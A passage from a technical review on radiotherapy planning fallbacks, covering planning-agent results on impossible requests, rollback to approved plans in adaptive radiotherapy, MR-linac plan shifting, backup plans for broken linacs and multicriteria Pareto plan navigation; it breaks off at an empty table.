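With Terra or a script, every system submitted a plan for every achievable request and received full credit for the decision. But 24% of these plans missed at least one hard goal that the stored plan had met. Most misses were in target dose (by 0.2 to 9.7 Gy) or the body's maximum dose (by 1.3 to 3.5 Gy). Each of these submissions listed its unmet goals, as the full agent's submissions did for impossible requests.

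Nusrat and Thind then raised the script's limit from 500 to 5,000 iterations per optimisation. Plans for the same six patients still failed, and the D99 of their main target changed by no more than 0.02 Gy. The optimiser had converged on the best answer to the objectives it was given, but those objectives were poor. Convergence is therefore weak evidence that a request is impossible.

The weights probably explain much of the difference. The search that produced the stored plans gave hard goals 1,000 times the weight of soft ones. The script started every goal at a weight of 1 and doubled a target's weight after each failure, so a target's weight could reach only 4 by the third optimisation. A sensible retry would greatly increase the weight of the hard goals.

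### What the benchmark leaves open

Language-model planners also tend to carry on with impossible tasks in tests outside medicine. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), the systems recognised only 32 of 360 unsolvable episodes (8.9%), but wrongly declared a solvable one impossible just once in 1,440. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that GPT-5.5, the best model tested on this measure, carried on with 23.5% of tasks for which it lacked a necessary capability. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that models detect conflicts written in their instructions far better than unstated gaps in information. An escalation from a capable model is worth taking seriously, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the request is achievable.

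OpenGray covers one dataset, one part of the body, two kinds of contradiction and two language models. Its achievable requests tighten only the spinal cord limit, so it doesn't test whether a system can tell an overlap that makes a request impossible from one just small enough to allow it. Nusrat and Thind also warn that developers can tune their systems to the tasks now that the tasks are public, and say that future versions will need hidden types of conflict.

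The plans had no machine constraints. None of the 540 submitted plans met the limit that applied to the dataset's reference plans on beam complexity, which is how sharply the intensity varies across each beam. On that measure, the full agent's median was about 2.8 times that of the script-based systems. Machine constraints can only rule out plans, so the proofs of contradiction would still hold. The requests found to be achievable are less certain to remain so, because some of the stored plans might not be deliverable.

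A clinic can compare O with m + n without a newer language model, though a newer one might handle the overlaps better. The pathway can run that check, along with checks on the written goals and the field length, before an agent begins planning. If the checks find no problem and the plan still misses a hard goal, the planner should try once more with the hard goals weighted far above the rest.

If that also fails, staff have no plan and no proof that the request is impossible. The software should label the request "unresolved" when it escalates the case. A physician who reads "impossible" might relax the spinal cord limit even though a plan with better weights would have met it.

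## Returning to a previously approved plan

A physician who receives an unresolved request may still have a patient to treat that day. The quickest option is often to roll back to an earlier plan. But conditions may have changed since a physician approved that plan, so staff need to check them again.

### What an approval covers

A physician approves a plan for a particular machine, prescription and point in the course of treatment, and for the patient's anatomy as it appears on the planning scan. If a prostate patient's bladder is fuller on the day of treatment than it was on the scan, the same beams may miss part of the prostate or reach more of the bowel.

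A plan also contains instructions for particular hardware. A linear accelerator, or linac, produces the beam and shapes it with thin metal leaves, whose width can differ between linacs in the same clinic. *Automated conversion of Millennium‐120 VMAT plans to HDMLC geometry* describes a centre whose only linac with high-definition leaves was out of service for much of its first months. That linac's patients needed new plans, which took staff a long time to make.

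The prescription can change during treatment. In Rochester, 30 of the 50 patients that Zheng and colleagues reviewed had 25 sessions to the prostate bed and nearby lymph nodes, then 13 to the prostate bed alone. The plan for the first phase has a valid approval, but using it in the second phase would irradiate the lymph nodes again.

The dose already delivered matters most in short courses. Suppose the bowel has a limit of 33 Gy over five sessions, an average of 6.6 Gy per session. Because the bowel lay close to the target, the physician accepted 7 Gy in each of the first four sessions, for a total of 28 Gy. On the fifth day, the old plan would give the bowel 6 Gy, which is below the average limit but would bring the total to 34 Gy, 1 Gy over the full-course limit. Adding the doses assumes that the same piece of bowel receives the highest dose every day, so the total is a cautious upper estimate.

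A session that stops partway creates a similar problem, because restarting the full plan would give the patient part of the dose twice. In *Facilitating 1.5T MR‐Linac adoption* (Michel, Paquier and colleagues, 2025), a Brussels team reports seven interruptions that required a separate plan to finish the session, each causing a delay of about 30 minutes. *Formulation of objective indices to quantify machine failure risk analysis* calls for checking the remaining beam segments and monitor units, which measure the machine's output, after a breakdown.

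Before using an old plan, staff should therefore repeat these checks:

| What staff confirm | How |
|---|---|
| It is the right plan | The patient, plan version and approval match the record, and the settings on the machine match those in the planning system |
| It fits the anatomy | Software recalculates the dose on the day's scan, using contours that staff have reviewed |
| It lines up properly | Staff check the position of the most important target and the nearest organ, as well as the overall match |
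| The machine can deliver it | The plan belongs to this machine or a matched one, and an independent dose calculation agrees |
| The prescription is current | The treatment phase, dose per session and number of remaining sessions match |
| The total dose is acceptable | The dose so far plus the day's dose stays within the organ limits |
| The anatomy is stable | A second scan, just before the beam starts, shows the target still in place |

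Software can do some of this. An ESTRO (2026) abstract describes an adaptive programme on Accuray's Radixact linac in which scripts confirm the patient and prescription before adaptation begins. Later scripts check that the new plan is safe and that every setting sent to the machine agrees with the planning system. The checks caught small and erroneous target contours, which staff corrected. A clinic could run the scripts that check the patient, prescription and machine settings unchanged on an old plan.

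### Choosing between the scheduled and adapted plans

The scheduled plan in online adaptive radiotherapy is the best-documented example of rollback. The software calculates it at every session, so staff can see what the fallback would do before they need it.

Clinicians still need a rule for choosing between the previously approved plan and the adapted one. *Moderately Hypofractionated Online Adaptive Radiotherapy for Cervical Cancer* describes a rule that puts target coverage first. Where achievable, at least 95% of the target must receive the full dose, and at least 99% must receive 95% of that dose. If both plans pass, the physician picks the one that spares the organs better. This works well when at least one plan is good, but a recovery pathway must also cover cases where neither is.

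In *Integration of AI-Based Synthetic CT Generation and Auto-Segmentation for CBCT-Guided Adaptive Radiotherapy*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in Beijing recalculated the original plans of 21 prostate patients on one day's scan each. Under their rule, a patient needed a new plan if target coverage fell below 90% or an organ's dose exceeded its limit by more than 10%. Fourteen of the 21 plans failed, ten on coverage and four on organ dose.

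None of the 21 original plans reached the usual coverage goal of 95%. The seven that passed therefore had coverage between 90% and 95%, which is high enough to keep an existing plan but too low for a new one. A looser limit for keeping a plan can be reasonable, since replanning takes time and carries risks. But the clinic should decide how many sessions in a row a patient may be treated with coverage in that range.

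Ray and colleagues recommend agreeing before the first session on when staff should use the adapted plan, use the scheduled plan or restart. They suggest a simple decision tree based on calculation failures and mandatory limits.

### How often staff use the scheduled plan

Staff rarely choose the scheduled plan, though the rate varies between hospitals. *The Art of Adapting* (Kiss, Fredette and colleagues) has the largest sample cited here and covers 1,293 sessions for 233 patients at Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia. *Beyond conventional bounds* (Gonzalez, Visak and colleagues, 2024) studied high-dose lung treatments in Dallas. *Daily online adaptation enhances target coverage in prostate cancer radiotherapy* (Malygina, Salazar Zuniga and colleagues, 2025) reports prostate figures from Saarland University Medical Center in Germany, and *Two-Year Experience with CBCT-Guided Online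 Adaptive Radiotherapy for Gynaecological Cancer* (Barten, Goudschaal and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from Amsterdam.

| Study | Treatment site | Sessions | Adapted plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss and colleagues | Prostate, pelvis, abdomen, liver and pancreas | 1,293 | 88% |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | Lung | 105 | 92% |
| Malygina and colleagues | Prostate | 422 | All but three |
| ESTRO | Endometrium, after surgery | 276 | All but one |
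| Barten and colleagues | Cervix and endometrium | 492 | All but one |

These figures count choices, many of them between two usable plans, so they don't show how often adaptation failed. In 64% of the Fox Chase sessions that used the scheduled plan, it was chosen because the two plans were comparable. In the other 36%, or roughly 4% of all sessions, it was chosen because it was better.

The choice of plan also depended on which physician was on duty. Covering physicians, who stand in for the one who prescribed the treatment, handled 57% of sessions. The odds of choosing the adapted plan were 1.6 times as high when the prescribing physician decided as when a covering physician did. A covering physician may feel safer with a plan that a colleague has already approved, or may not know why the colleague wanted to adapt. Two patients with the same anatomy could therefore get different plans depending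 on who is on duty, which is a good argument for a written rule.

With an adapted plan, 56% of sessions took over 30 minutes, compared with 27% with the scheduled plan. Some of that difference may come from differences between the patients, because the system generates both plans before anyone chooses one. By then, most of the time that returning to the scheduled plan might have saved has already passed.

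The Radixact figure comes from the Royal Marsden in London, where staff had cut the margins for these patients. *Initial clinical experience of RayStation-based online adaptive RT using Radixact* (Blasiak-Wal, Hogg and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be an earlier count from the same programme, covering 225 sessions in which staff again used the scheduled plan only once. The margin around the vaginal vault fell from 10–15 mm, depending on direction, to 7 mm. The near-perfect adaptation rate reflects well on the adapted plans, but it also means staff have almost no practice in using the fallback.

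### What rollback costs in dose

Malygina and colleagues compared adapted and scheduled plans for 43 prostate patients at Saarland, all prescribed 60 Gy in 20 sessions. Each patient had three nested targets with different doses, and the study required at least 95% of each target's volume to receive at least 95% of that target's dose. Adapted plans met this requirement for every target in 418 of the 422 sessions. Scheduled plans met it in 41% to 84% of sessions, depending on the target.

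Adaptation raised D95 modestly, by a median of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, but on a few days the scheduled plan's D95 fell below 80% for one of the two larger targets. Doses to the organs at risk barely differed, though some rectal measures were better with the scheduled plan by less than one percentage point.

An underdose in one session matters less in a long course. If part of the target receives only 80% of its dose in one of 20 equal sessions, it loses 1% of its total dose. In a five-session course it loses 4%. This arithmetic suggests that a clinic should allow rollback more readily in long courses, but it ignores the biological effects of dose per session and assumes that the shortfall happens only once. If the anatomy has changed permanently, the same part of the target will be underdosed in every remaining session.

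The Saarland comparison used the same margins for both plans, so it doesn't show how adaptation compares with conventional treatment, where margins are usually wider. Malygina and colleagues also excluded 555 of the original 980 sessions because the volume of the prostate outline differed by more than 15% from the one on the planning scan.

In 485 of the excluded sessions, the prostate outline drawn that day was larger than the one in the reference plan. Staff had used MRI to draw the reference outline but didn't always refer to the MRI during sessions, and without it they tended to include surrounding tissue. The scheduled plan met the goals for one target in only 2.3% of these sessions, but much of this apparent failure came from how staff drew the prostate. A pathway triggered by poor coverage should therefore first compare the target's volume with the original, as Zurich's 20% rule does.

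In the lung study, scheduled plans met the coverage goal for the full target in 37% of sessions, and adapted plans met it in 100%. The 100% partly reflects the team's method of scaling its plans so that 95% of the target received the full dose. A more useful comparison is coverage of the tumour and the space it moves through as the patient breathes, without the outer safety margin. Scheduled plans met the goal for that smaller volume in 83% of sessions and adapted plans in 94%.

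Many scheduled plans therefore covered the tumour but not the full safety margin. That is a smaller failure, but the margin exists because the patient can still move between the scan and the end of treatment. Staff should see the coverage figures for both the tumour and the margin when they decide, and a second scan becomes more important if the margin is thin.

### When the scheduled plan is also wrong

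Returning to the previously approved plan rarely rescued a session in Rochester. Zheng and colleagues report that nine of more than 1,000 sessions there were aborted. Staff stopped four because gas had badly deformed the rectum and target, and two because the patient could no longer hold a full bladder. In two more, the software crashed because a contour extended beyond the body outline.

The only described rollback after a software fault came about 20 minutes into a session. The Ethos had finished the adapted plan but failed to register this, so staff treated the patient with the scheduled plan. The numbers are approximate, since the descriptions account for eight aborted sessions and a table in the paper lists seven cases of severe gas instead of four. *Automated planning architectures for online adaptive radiotherapy* (Cui, Chan and Zheng, 2026), a review that shares an author with the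 paper, also notes that the totals don't fully reconcile.

Most of these sessions had to be restarted, because switching to the scheduled plan doesn't remove gas from the rectum. The scheduled plan depends on the same anatomy as the adapted plan and usually fits it less well. It is more useful when the anatomy is fine but the software has failed.

Physicians in Rochester also used scheduled plans when an adapted plan had an unacceptable hotspot. The clinic required hotspots to stay below 110% of the prescription and preferred them below 105%. One physician rejected an adapted plan with a hotspot of 118.1%, and another rejected one of 110.5% because it lay next to the rectum. In both cases, the adapted plan covered the target and spared the organs better than the scheduled plan did. The team estimates that unacceptable hotspots affected about 10% of cases at first, and 5% after it began updating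 the planning goals in some patients' reference plans, which reduces the need to return to the scheduled plan.

In about 4% of cases, the scheduled plan itself was wrong. Many of these patients had two targets, the prostate bed and the pelvic lymph nodes, which can shift relative to each other. The Ethos aligns the scheduled plan by maximising the overlap between all the day's targets and all the original ones. The lymph node target was larger, so it dominated the alignment and left the prostate bed out of position.

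This underdosed the back of the prostate bed in one patient, while in another it underdosed the front and gave the rectum too much radiation. In conventional treatment, therapists could have lined up the prostate bed or its border with the rectum by hand, but the Ethos workflow doesn't allow manual alignment. It also doesn't overlay the day's scan on the original, so staff could see the error only in the dose map and dose statistics.

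Adapted plans avoid this error because the software optimises them for the targets' positions that day. The danger is that staff will assume the scheduled plan is the same as conventional treatment and approve it after a quick look. For patients with two targets that can move separately, the pathway should require a coverage figure for each target. If coverage of the smaller target is too low, staff can reposition the patient and start again, or treat on a system that allows manual alignment.

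### Moving the old plan on an MR-linac

An MR-linac combines a linac with an MRI scanner. On the Elekta Unity, staff can shift an existing plan to the target's new position, which the manufacturer calls "adapt-to-position". The software aligns the planning scan with the day's MRI and moves or adjusts the beam openings without changing the contours. The slower option, "adapt-to-shape", updates the contours and can optimise an entirely new plan.

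Shifting is closer to rollback than to full re-planning, but it can change the shape and strength of the beams, so staff need to approve the result. It also corrects only for movement of the whole anatomy together, so it can't fit both organs if the rectum swells while the prostate stays still.

The dose figures may not show this problem. Cui and colleagues explain that the software optimises and evaluates a shifted plan on the original scan and contours. A plan can therefore look excellent on anatomy the patient no longer has. In five example cases they cite, the faster shifting methods didn't consistently meet the dose limits when researchers recalculated the plans on the day's anatomy. A clinic that uses shifting as a fallback should do this recalculation for at least the organs closest to the target.

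Using the shift alone saves time. In Brussels, Michel and colleagues did this in 229 of 726 sessions (31.5%), which averaged 32 minutes on the couch, compared with 53 minutes for full adaptation. Another 73 sessions involved more than one adaptation, for instance because the patient moved or the bladder filled, and averaged 73 minutes. The team went straight to full adaptation for prostate patients, who were likely to need new contours anyway, to save the time spent deciding.

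*Risk analysis of the Unity 1.5T MR‐Linac adapt‐to‐shape workflow* lists the highest-scoring failures from an earlier analysis of shifting, including bringing in the wrong patient, transferring the wrong scan and aligning the images badly. Most of these are identity or alignment errors, so staff should still check for both when they choose shifting to save time.

The Unity has an even faster correction called baseline shift, which staff can use during beam delivery. It moves the leaves to follow the target and recalculates the dose, but doesn't re-optimise or rescale the plan. In *Dosimetric impact of baseline shift plan in a magnetic resonance linear accelerator*, Tanaka, Kadoya and colleagues (2026) simulated movements of 1 to 10 mm for 30 patients with prostate, liver or pancreatic cancer. Target coverage was about as good as with the slower methods, but for prostate and pancreatic cancer,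 backward movements of every size increased the maximum dose in the target.

The direction of movement matters because the leaves slide along the length of the body, so they can follow a target towards the head or feet. Each leaf is about 7 mm wide, so the opening can't follow a small backward movement exactly. The software averages the positions of neighbouring leaves instead. A clinic could allow this correction for lengthwise movements and require a dose review, or full adaptation, for backward ones.

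### Giving the scheduled plan wider margins

The Würzburg team warned that the scheduled plan may be a poor fallback if a clinic has cut its margins. The scheduled plan has to allow for changes since the planning scan, whereas an adapted plan starts from the day's scan. If a target has moved 9 mm since the planning scan, a plan with a 10 mm margin may still cover it, but one with a 7 mm margin probably won't.

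Ray and colleagues give a method for building the Ethos scheduled plan with standard margins and the adapted plans with smaller ones:

1. The planner creates a standard target with the usual margin, an adaptive target with the smaller margin, and a final target. At first, the final target is a copy of the standard one.
2. The planner assigns all target dose goals to the final target, makes an acceptable plan and exports it.
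3. The planner redefines the final target as a copy of the adaptive one and re-optimises. The organ goals may need tightening, because a smaller target makes it easier to spare the organs.
4. The planner imports the plan from step 2. The Ethos automatically creates two versions of it. One keeps the original monitor units and so preserves the dose to the wider target, while the other re-optimises for the smaller target.
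5. The physician reviews both versions but approves only the first, which becomes the scheduled plan. The second is a preview of what the adapted plans should look like. Staff check that it treats the smaller target properly and hasn't been optimised for the wider one.

At each session, the software offers a scheduled plan with a wide margin and an adapted plan with a small one. Staff can judge both by how well they cover the adaptive target on that day's scan. The scheduled plan's wider margin allows for movement since the planning scan, so the plan is adequate if the adaptive target is still inside its high-dose region.

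The drawback is that healthy tissue receives a higher dose whenever staff use the scheduled plan. That may be acceptable for one session in a long course, but it could exceed a bowel dose limit in a short one. Step 5 is also easy to get wrong. Approving the second version would leave the clinic with the small-margin fallback it was trying to avoid, so the final physics check should confirm which version the physician approved.

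Ray and colleagues base the method on clinical experience and give no figures for how often the wider plan rescues a session. Two of the five authors receive consulting fees from Varian, which makes the Ethos. The geometric argument still justifies the extra planning work for clinics that cut their margins substantially. A simpler alternative is to keep a separate non-adaptive plan with standard margins under its own instructions, but staff then have to switch between the two.

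When an adapted plan exceeds a critical limit, staff can use the scheduled plan instead. They can also cancel, revise the planning instructions and start again, or change the contours to influence the optimiser, for example by drawing an organ slightly larger so that the dose stays further away. Changing the contours can work, but the dose statistics then describe the altered outline instead of the real organ. Ray and colleagues suggest that planners add a spare structure to the reference plan for this purpose, because staff can't create one during the session.

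Sometimes the Ethos produces no adapted plan. The cause may be a glitch, and a tiny, clinically insignificant contour edit can make the software try again. But the system is also designed to withhold plans that fail its safety checks, for instance because part of the target lies outside the field. Staff should review the target and the most important organs before retrying, since whatever blocked the adapted plan may also make the scheduled plan unsuitable.

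### Backup plans for a broken machine

If a linac is unavailable, a clinic can use a backup plan prepared in advance for a different linac. *Patient experience of head and neck treatment on a 1.5 T MR-Linac* describes a trial in which each patient had a plan for the MR-linac and a standard plan for a conventional linac, because longer gaps in treatment can worsen the outcome of head and neck cancer. The team recorded whether it used the backup because of planned maintenance, a breakdown or a patient who couldn't tolerate the longer sessions. Separating these reasons is useful because a better service contract could reduce breakdowns but wouldn't help patients tolerate the sessions.

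A backup plan may need its own scan. Most of the Brussels patients had a CT scan as well as a planning MRI, partly so that staff could treat them on a conventional linac if necessary.

Planning software can automate much of the work. *Reducing treatment delays with fallback planning in RayStation*, a paper from the software's maker, RaySearch, describes dose mimicking. After a physician approves the original plan, the software optimises a plan for another machine to reproduce the same dose. It penalises organ doses only where they exceed those in the original plan, and target doses where they have become less uniform. Staff choose a stored backup plan, set the session from which it will be used and approve it before treatment. They can then add up the dose from both machines and return to the original plan once the first machine is repaired.

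The company quotes a clinic in Colombia where replacement parts could take up to a month to arrive. It also says that automated contouring, standard protocols and backup plans together saved 70% of the planning effort after a breakdown, but that figure comes from a customer, with no controlled comparison.

A backup plan that copies the original dose also copies the assumptions behind it. If the original plan has small margins because staff expected to adapt it every day, those margins will be too small on a machine that can't adapt the plan. The backup should use standard margins, and staff should check it against a recent scan if the patient has lost weight or the tumour has shrunk.

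Contingency plans reduce delays but don't eliminate them. Wells and Kirby (2025), in *A service evaluation of the clinical contingencies implemented during a Linac replacement*, followed 855 patients at a centre that was replacing its linacs. The programme affected 184 of them, and even with contingency plans in place, 113 of those (about three in five) had a longer overall course of treatment.

### Keeping the best plan from an optimisation run

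An optimiser or planning agent may produce a good plan and then make it worse. The Dallas agents, for example, scored lower on average in their last round than in their best one, so software that keeps only the latest attempt can lose a better plan.

The system can save every complete plan along with its contours, goals and calculated dose. It should rank them by hard goals first. A plan that meets every hard goal and 88% of the soft ones should rank above a plan that meets 95% of the soft goals but overdoses the spinal cord. If the time limit passes or the optimiser crashes, staff can review the best saved plan instead of starting again.

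Unlike the scheduled plan, a saved plan has no physician approval, so it needs the same review and independent dose check as any new plan. It is also specific to the contours used to create it. If staff correct the target after the second round, the software should recalculate the earlier plans on the new contours before ranking them again, or delete them. Intermediate results with only an approximate dose calculation shouldn't count as complete plans.

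### When postponing is safer

Postponing treatment can also harm the patient. *Linear accelerator (linac) downtime analysis assisted with a Large Language Model (LLM)* cites research suggesting that even one day's interruption may reduce local control of head and neck cancer by 1.4%. For such a patient, a scheduled plan that slightly underdoses one edge of the target is probably better than no treatment that day. If one of 30 sessions delivers only 90% of its planned dose to that edge, the edge loses about 0.3% of its total dose.

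The case for waiting is stronger if the old plan would exceed an organ's hard dose limit. Staff can make up a missed session, sometimes on the same day or with an adjusted schedule, but they can't remove a dose after delivering it. The case is strongest in a short course with a high dose per session, where each session is a large share of the treatment.

Staff should also postpone treatment if they can't tell what the old plan would do, for example because the scan is too poor to show the target, the contours are still in dispute, or nobody knows how much dose the patient received before an interruption. Staff can't rely on the plan's earlier approval in these cases because they can't complete the checks that would make it valid again.

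Many postponements can be short, as when a patient only needs to pass gas or empty their bladder. If a patient's plan has to be rolled back twice for the same reason, the planner should revise the reference plan before the next session.

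## Offering alternative plans with different trade-offs

Postponing treatment gives gas time to pass and engineers time to repair a machine, but it doesn't resolve a conflict between treatment goals. If a salivary gland lies against the target today, it will probably lie there tomorrow, so a clinician has to decide which goal to compromise. Software can help by offering several plans, each with a different trade-off.

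### Comparing four plans

Suppose a head and neck patient has four possible plans, and the physician cares about target coverage and the mean dose to one parotid gland.

| Plan | Target coverage | Mean parotid dose |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 30 Gy |
| B | 95% | 24 Gy |
| C | 90% | 19 Gy |
| D | 94% | 27 Gy |

One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. B dominates D because it covers more of the target and gives the parotid 3 Gy less. None of A, B and C dominates another, because among these three, a plan that covers more of the target also gives the parotid a higher dose.

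A plan is Pareto-optimal if no feasible plan dominates it. *Projections onto the Pareto surface in multicriteria radiation therapy optimization* (Bokrantz and Miettinen, 2015) defines this formally for goals f₁ to fₙ, where lower values are better. A feasible plan x* is Pareto-optimal if no feasible plan x has fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(x*) for every goal and fᵢ(x) < fᵢ(x*) for at least one. This compares x* with every feasible plan, including those nobody has calculated, so the table is enough to establish that D is not Pareto-optimal but not that A, B and C are.

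If the limits are at least 95% coverage and at most 26 Gy to the parotid, only B passes. If the parotid limit is 22 Gy, none of the four plans passes, but the set shows how far one limit must be relaxed to meet the other. B meets the coverage limit but exceeds the parotid limit by 2 Gy, while C meets the parotid limit but falls 5 percentage points short on coverage. Moving from A to B lowers the parotid dose by 2 Gy for each percentage point of coverage lost, but moving from B to C lowers it by only 1 Gy per point.

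Whether one plan dominates another depends on which goals the software counts. D might be better than B if B put a hotspot in the jaw. Dickhoff, Kerkhof and colleagues describe this problem in *End-user validation of BRIGHT with custom-developed graphical user interface* (2026), which covers brachytherapy, where clinicians place radioactive sources in or near the tumour. Optimising only the official goals for coverage and organ sparing gave unacceptable plans for cervical cancer, because the dose had undesirable features that those goals didn't measure. The team added a third group of goals to control these features. Software should therefore hide dominated plans only if it has counted everything the reviewer will judge.

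### Ways to make the alternatives

Multicriteria optimisation covers methods that treat the goals as separate aims and look for good compromises. The simplest method is a weighted sum. Suppose the software counts each point of missing coverage as w gray of parotid dose and picks the plan with the lowest total. With w = 1.5, A scores 2 × 1.5 + 30 = 33, B scores 31.5 and C scores 34, so the software picks B. It picks A if w is above 2 and C if w is below 1.

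Weighted sums can miss useful compromises. If B gave the parotid 27 Gy instead of 24, neither A nor C would dominate it, but no weight would select it, because it would need w below 1 to beat A and above 1.6 to beat C. *Comparing local and global optimization reveals untapped hybrid potentials* (2026) notes that weighted sums generally fail to find such plans.

A constraint sweep can find plans with different trade-offs. The software sets limits on all goals but one, optimises the remaining goal, then changes the limits and repeats. *ALMo* (Chen, Dullerud and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for cervical brachytherapy, maximising target coverage while keeping the dose to each organ below a limit. The number of runs grows quickly with the number of goals. Four limits for each of three organs give 64 combinations, and adding the three hotspot regions that ALMo also controls would give 4,096.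 ALMo narrows the search with an "aim" and a "limit" for each measure, which work much like soft and hard goals. It rules out plans that break a limit and gives less credit for improvements beyond an aim.

Another method ranks the goals. *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution* describes software that works through a clinical "wish list" in strict order. Of the four plans above, a list that starts with 95% coverage leads to B, and one that starts with the 22 Gy parotid limit leads to C. Each list produces one plan. Staff usually have to calibrate the list by trial and error, but they can do this before the clinic needs the fallback.

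### Navigating a database of plans

Commercial planning systems often calculate a set of Pareto-optimal plans first, then let the clinician move between them with sliders. When a slider moves, the software blends the doses of stored plans. For example, if plans B and C have mean parotid doses of 24 Gy and 19 Gy, a blend of 60% B and 40% C has a mean parotid dose of 22 Gy (0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 19). Coverage doesn't blend in proportion, so the software has to calculate it from the combined dose.

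Every plan in the collection must still meet the hard constraints. *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning* (2013) warns that constraints set too tightly leave no feasible plans, while loose ones create a range that takes too many plans to represent. It recommends treating negotiable requests as objectives. If a request is impossible, someone therefore has to turn at least one contested limit into an objective before the software can offer alternatives. The pathway should list the limits that staff may turn into objectives, and the radiation oncologist should approve that list.

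Bokrantz and Miettinen cite studies with five to ten objectives in which collections of fewer than about 20 plans had errors above 10%, and getting the error below 5% took up to about 75 plans. In the worst case, the number of plans needed can grow exponentially with the number of objectives, but *Calculating and controlling the error of discrete representations of Pareto surfaces* (Craft, 2009) found at most linear growth in radiotherapy examples with up to five dimensions.

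Standard software settings produce smaller collections of plans. Varian's Eclipse calculates 3N + 1 plans for N goals, or 31 plans for ten goals. RaySearch's RayStation calculates at least N + 1 plans and by default up to about 4N, or between 11 and about 40 plans for ten goals.

A limited collection of plans can mislead staff about what is possible. In *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)*, Howard, Meara and colleagues (2025) generated the same Eclipse collection ten times for one patient with throat cancer. In seven of the ten runs, the mean dose to the upper swallowing muscles could stay below 50 Gy while the plan met its more important goals. Howard and colleagues suggest that randomness in the optimiser may explain why the other runs differed. If the sliders can't reach a goal, staff should treat the request as unresolved, just as they would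 after a failed optimisation.

### Why the chosen plan can get worse

The navigated plan is a dose distribution with no machine instructions. Many systems build the stored plans from idealised beam intensities and a fast dose calculation. After the clinician chooses a plan, the software has to find leaf positions and beam settings that reproduce its dose, then recalculate the dose more accurately. The machine can't always deliver the dose the clinician chose.

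Storing deliverable plans avoids part of this problem, but a blend needs the beam segments of every plan in it and can take too long to deliver. *Deliverable navigation for multicriteria step and shoot IMRT treatment planning* (2012) found that limiting each blend to a few plans had little effect on quality.

In Howard and colleagues' plans for ten patients, conversion changed mean organ doses by up to 0.7 Gy and maximum doses by up to 1.8 Gy. The change pushed one patient's spinal canal over its dose limit, so the planner had to start again.

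The navigated plan can also be worse than necessary before conversion, because a blend of Pareto-optimal plans may not be Pareto-optimal itself. Bokrantz and Miettinen added a step that looks for a plan at least as good on every goal. On one prostate case and one head and neck case, it reduced mean organ doses by 3.1 Gy on average, or by 2.0 Gy when they also kept the navigated plan's dose-volume results from getting worse. Two patients are too few to predict the usual gain, but a 2 Gy improvement would have brought B within the 22 Gy parotid limit.

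A clinician's choice should remain provisional until the software has calculated the deliverable plan and rechecked every hard goal. For the spinal cord, a sensible choice would be a plan whose maximum dose is about 2 Gy below the limit.

### Adding the risk of complications

Dose limits are based on average patients, but two people can react differently to the same dose. *Bi-level Multi-criteria Optimization for Risk-informed Radiotherapy* (Schubert, Teichert and colleagues, 2026) builds a patient's predicted risk of radiation pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lungs, into the set of alternative plans. A model trained on 69 lung cancer patients estimates this risk from two lung dose measures, smoking status and breathing capacity.

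The method is bi-level because it puts the dose objectives first and the predicted risk second. A setting called ε limits how much the software may worsen the dose objectives to reduce the predicted risk. With ε = 10, a 1% reduction in predicted risk may worsen each dose objective by at most 0.1 units. Raising ε loosens this limit, so a low value suits a risk model that staff don't yet trust because it keeps the alternatives close to conventional plans.

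Schubert and colleagues compared a conventional plan with a risk-guided one for each of 19 past patients. The risk-guided plans lowered the predicted risk of pneumonitis by 7.7 percentage points on average but raised the mean heart dose by 1.7 Gy. The same model guided the optimisation and predicted the risk, so the study doesn't show that fewer patients would develop pneumonitis.

The target dose, measured as D98 for the tumour and its microscopic spread, also fell by only 1.2 on average but by 7.6, 10.9 and 17.0 in three patients. The paper gives the unit as a percentage in one place and gray in another, but a loss of 17 would be serious in either. The patient with that loss had a fall in predicted risk of just 2.4 points. The ε setting probably couldn't prevent these losses because it applied to the heart and spinal cord objectives, while separate constraints protected the target. A clinic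 using this method would need a firm limit on lost target dose for each patient.

### Learning the alternatives from past plans

Calculating a new collection of plans for each patient takes time, so researchers have tried to learn the range of good plans from earlier ones. *Generating Pareto optimal dose distributions for radiation therapy treatment planning* (2019) describes a forerunner based on 84,000 plans, 1,200 for each of 70 prostate patients, created by varying the goal weights.

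*Probabilistic Pareto plan generation for semiautomated multicriteria radiation therapy treatment planning* (Zhang, Bokrantz and Olsson, 2022) describes software that uses plans clinics have delivered to predict a typical dose for a new patient. The software then makes "tilted" predictions, which are deliberately optimistic about one group of goals, such as sparing the rectum. Each prediction becomes an objective, and a conventional optimiser calculates real plans that trade these objectives against each other. In tests on prostate patients, users could often navigate to a better plan than a single prediction produced.

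The last step matters because a blend of predicted doses may be physically impossible, especially if the predictions contain errors. Basing the objectives on past plans also keeps the collection small, since it covers only the range clinicians have found acceptable. This is also a weakness for a recovery pathway, because a patient with an unusual conflict may need a compromise the clinic has never made.

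More recent systems let users steer the prediction. *Demo* (2025) describes a system with sliders for each structure. In one head and neck example, prioritising organ sparing over an even target dose lowered the mean dose to the nearer parotid from 23.4 to 22.0 Gy in the plan that Eclipse then produced, while the dose to the lips rose slightly. *Learning the Dose Manifold* (2026) describes a generative model that adapts to different institutions' preferences without retraining. Its error per voxel was larger than a standard network's (1.57 against 1.23 Gy), but its error on dose-volume measures was smaller (0.88 against 1.03 Gy). Users could quickly preview a trade-off with such tools, but an optimiser would still have to make the plan.

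### Effects on time and plan quality

The evidence on multicriteria planning is favourable but limited. Wheeler (2021), in *Development of Pareto Guided Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, reviewed 12 clinical studies of plan navigation and found reported time savings of about 70% to 90%. Only two of the studies had at least 20 patients and used the same planning system for navigation and the comparison method. These two studies concerned head and neck cancer, and both found lower organ doses with navigation.

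For stomach cancer, *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy* reports that multicriteria optimisation gave a less even dose within the target but took a median of 37 minutes of active planning, compared with 91 minutes for conventional optimisation. In *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process in RayStation and used it for 41 patients at community sites in Maryland.

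| Study | Patients | Time | Plan quality |
|---|---|---|---|
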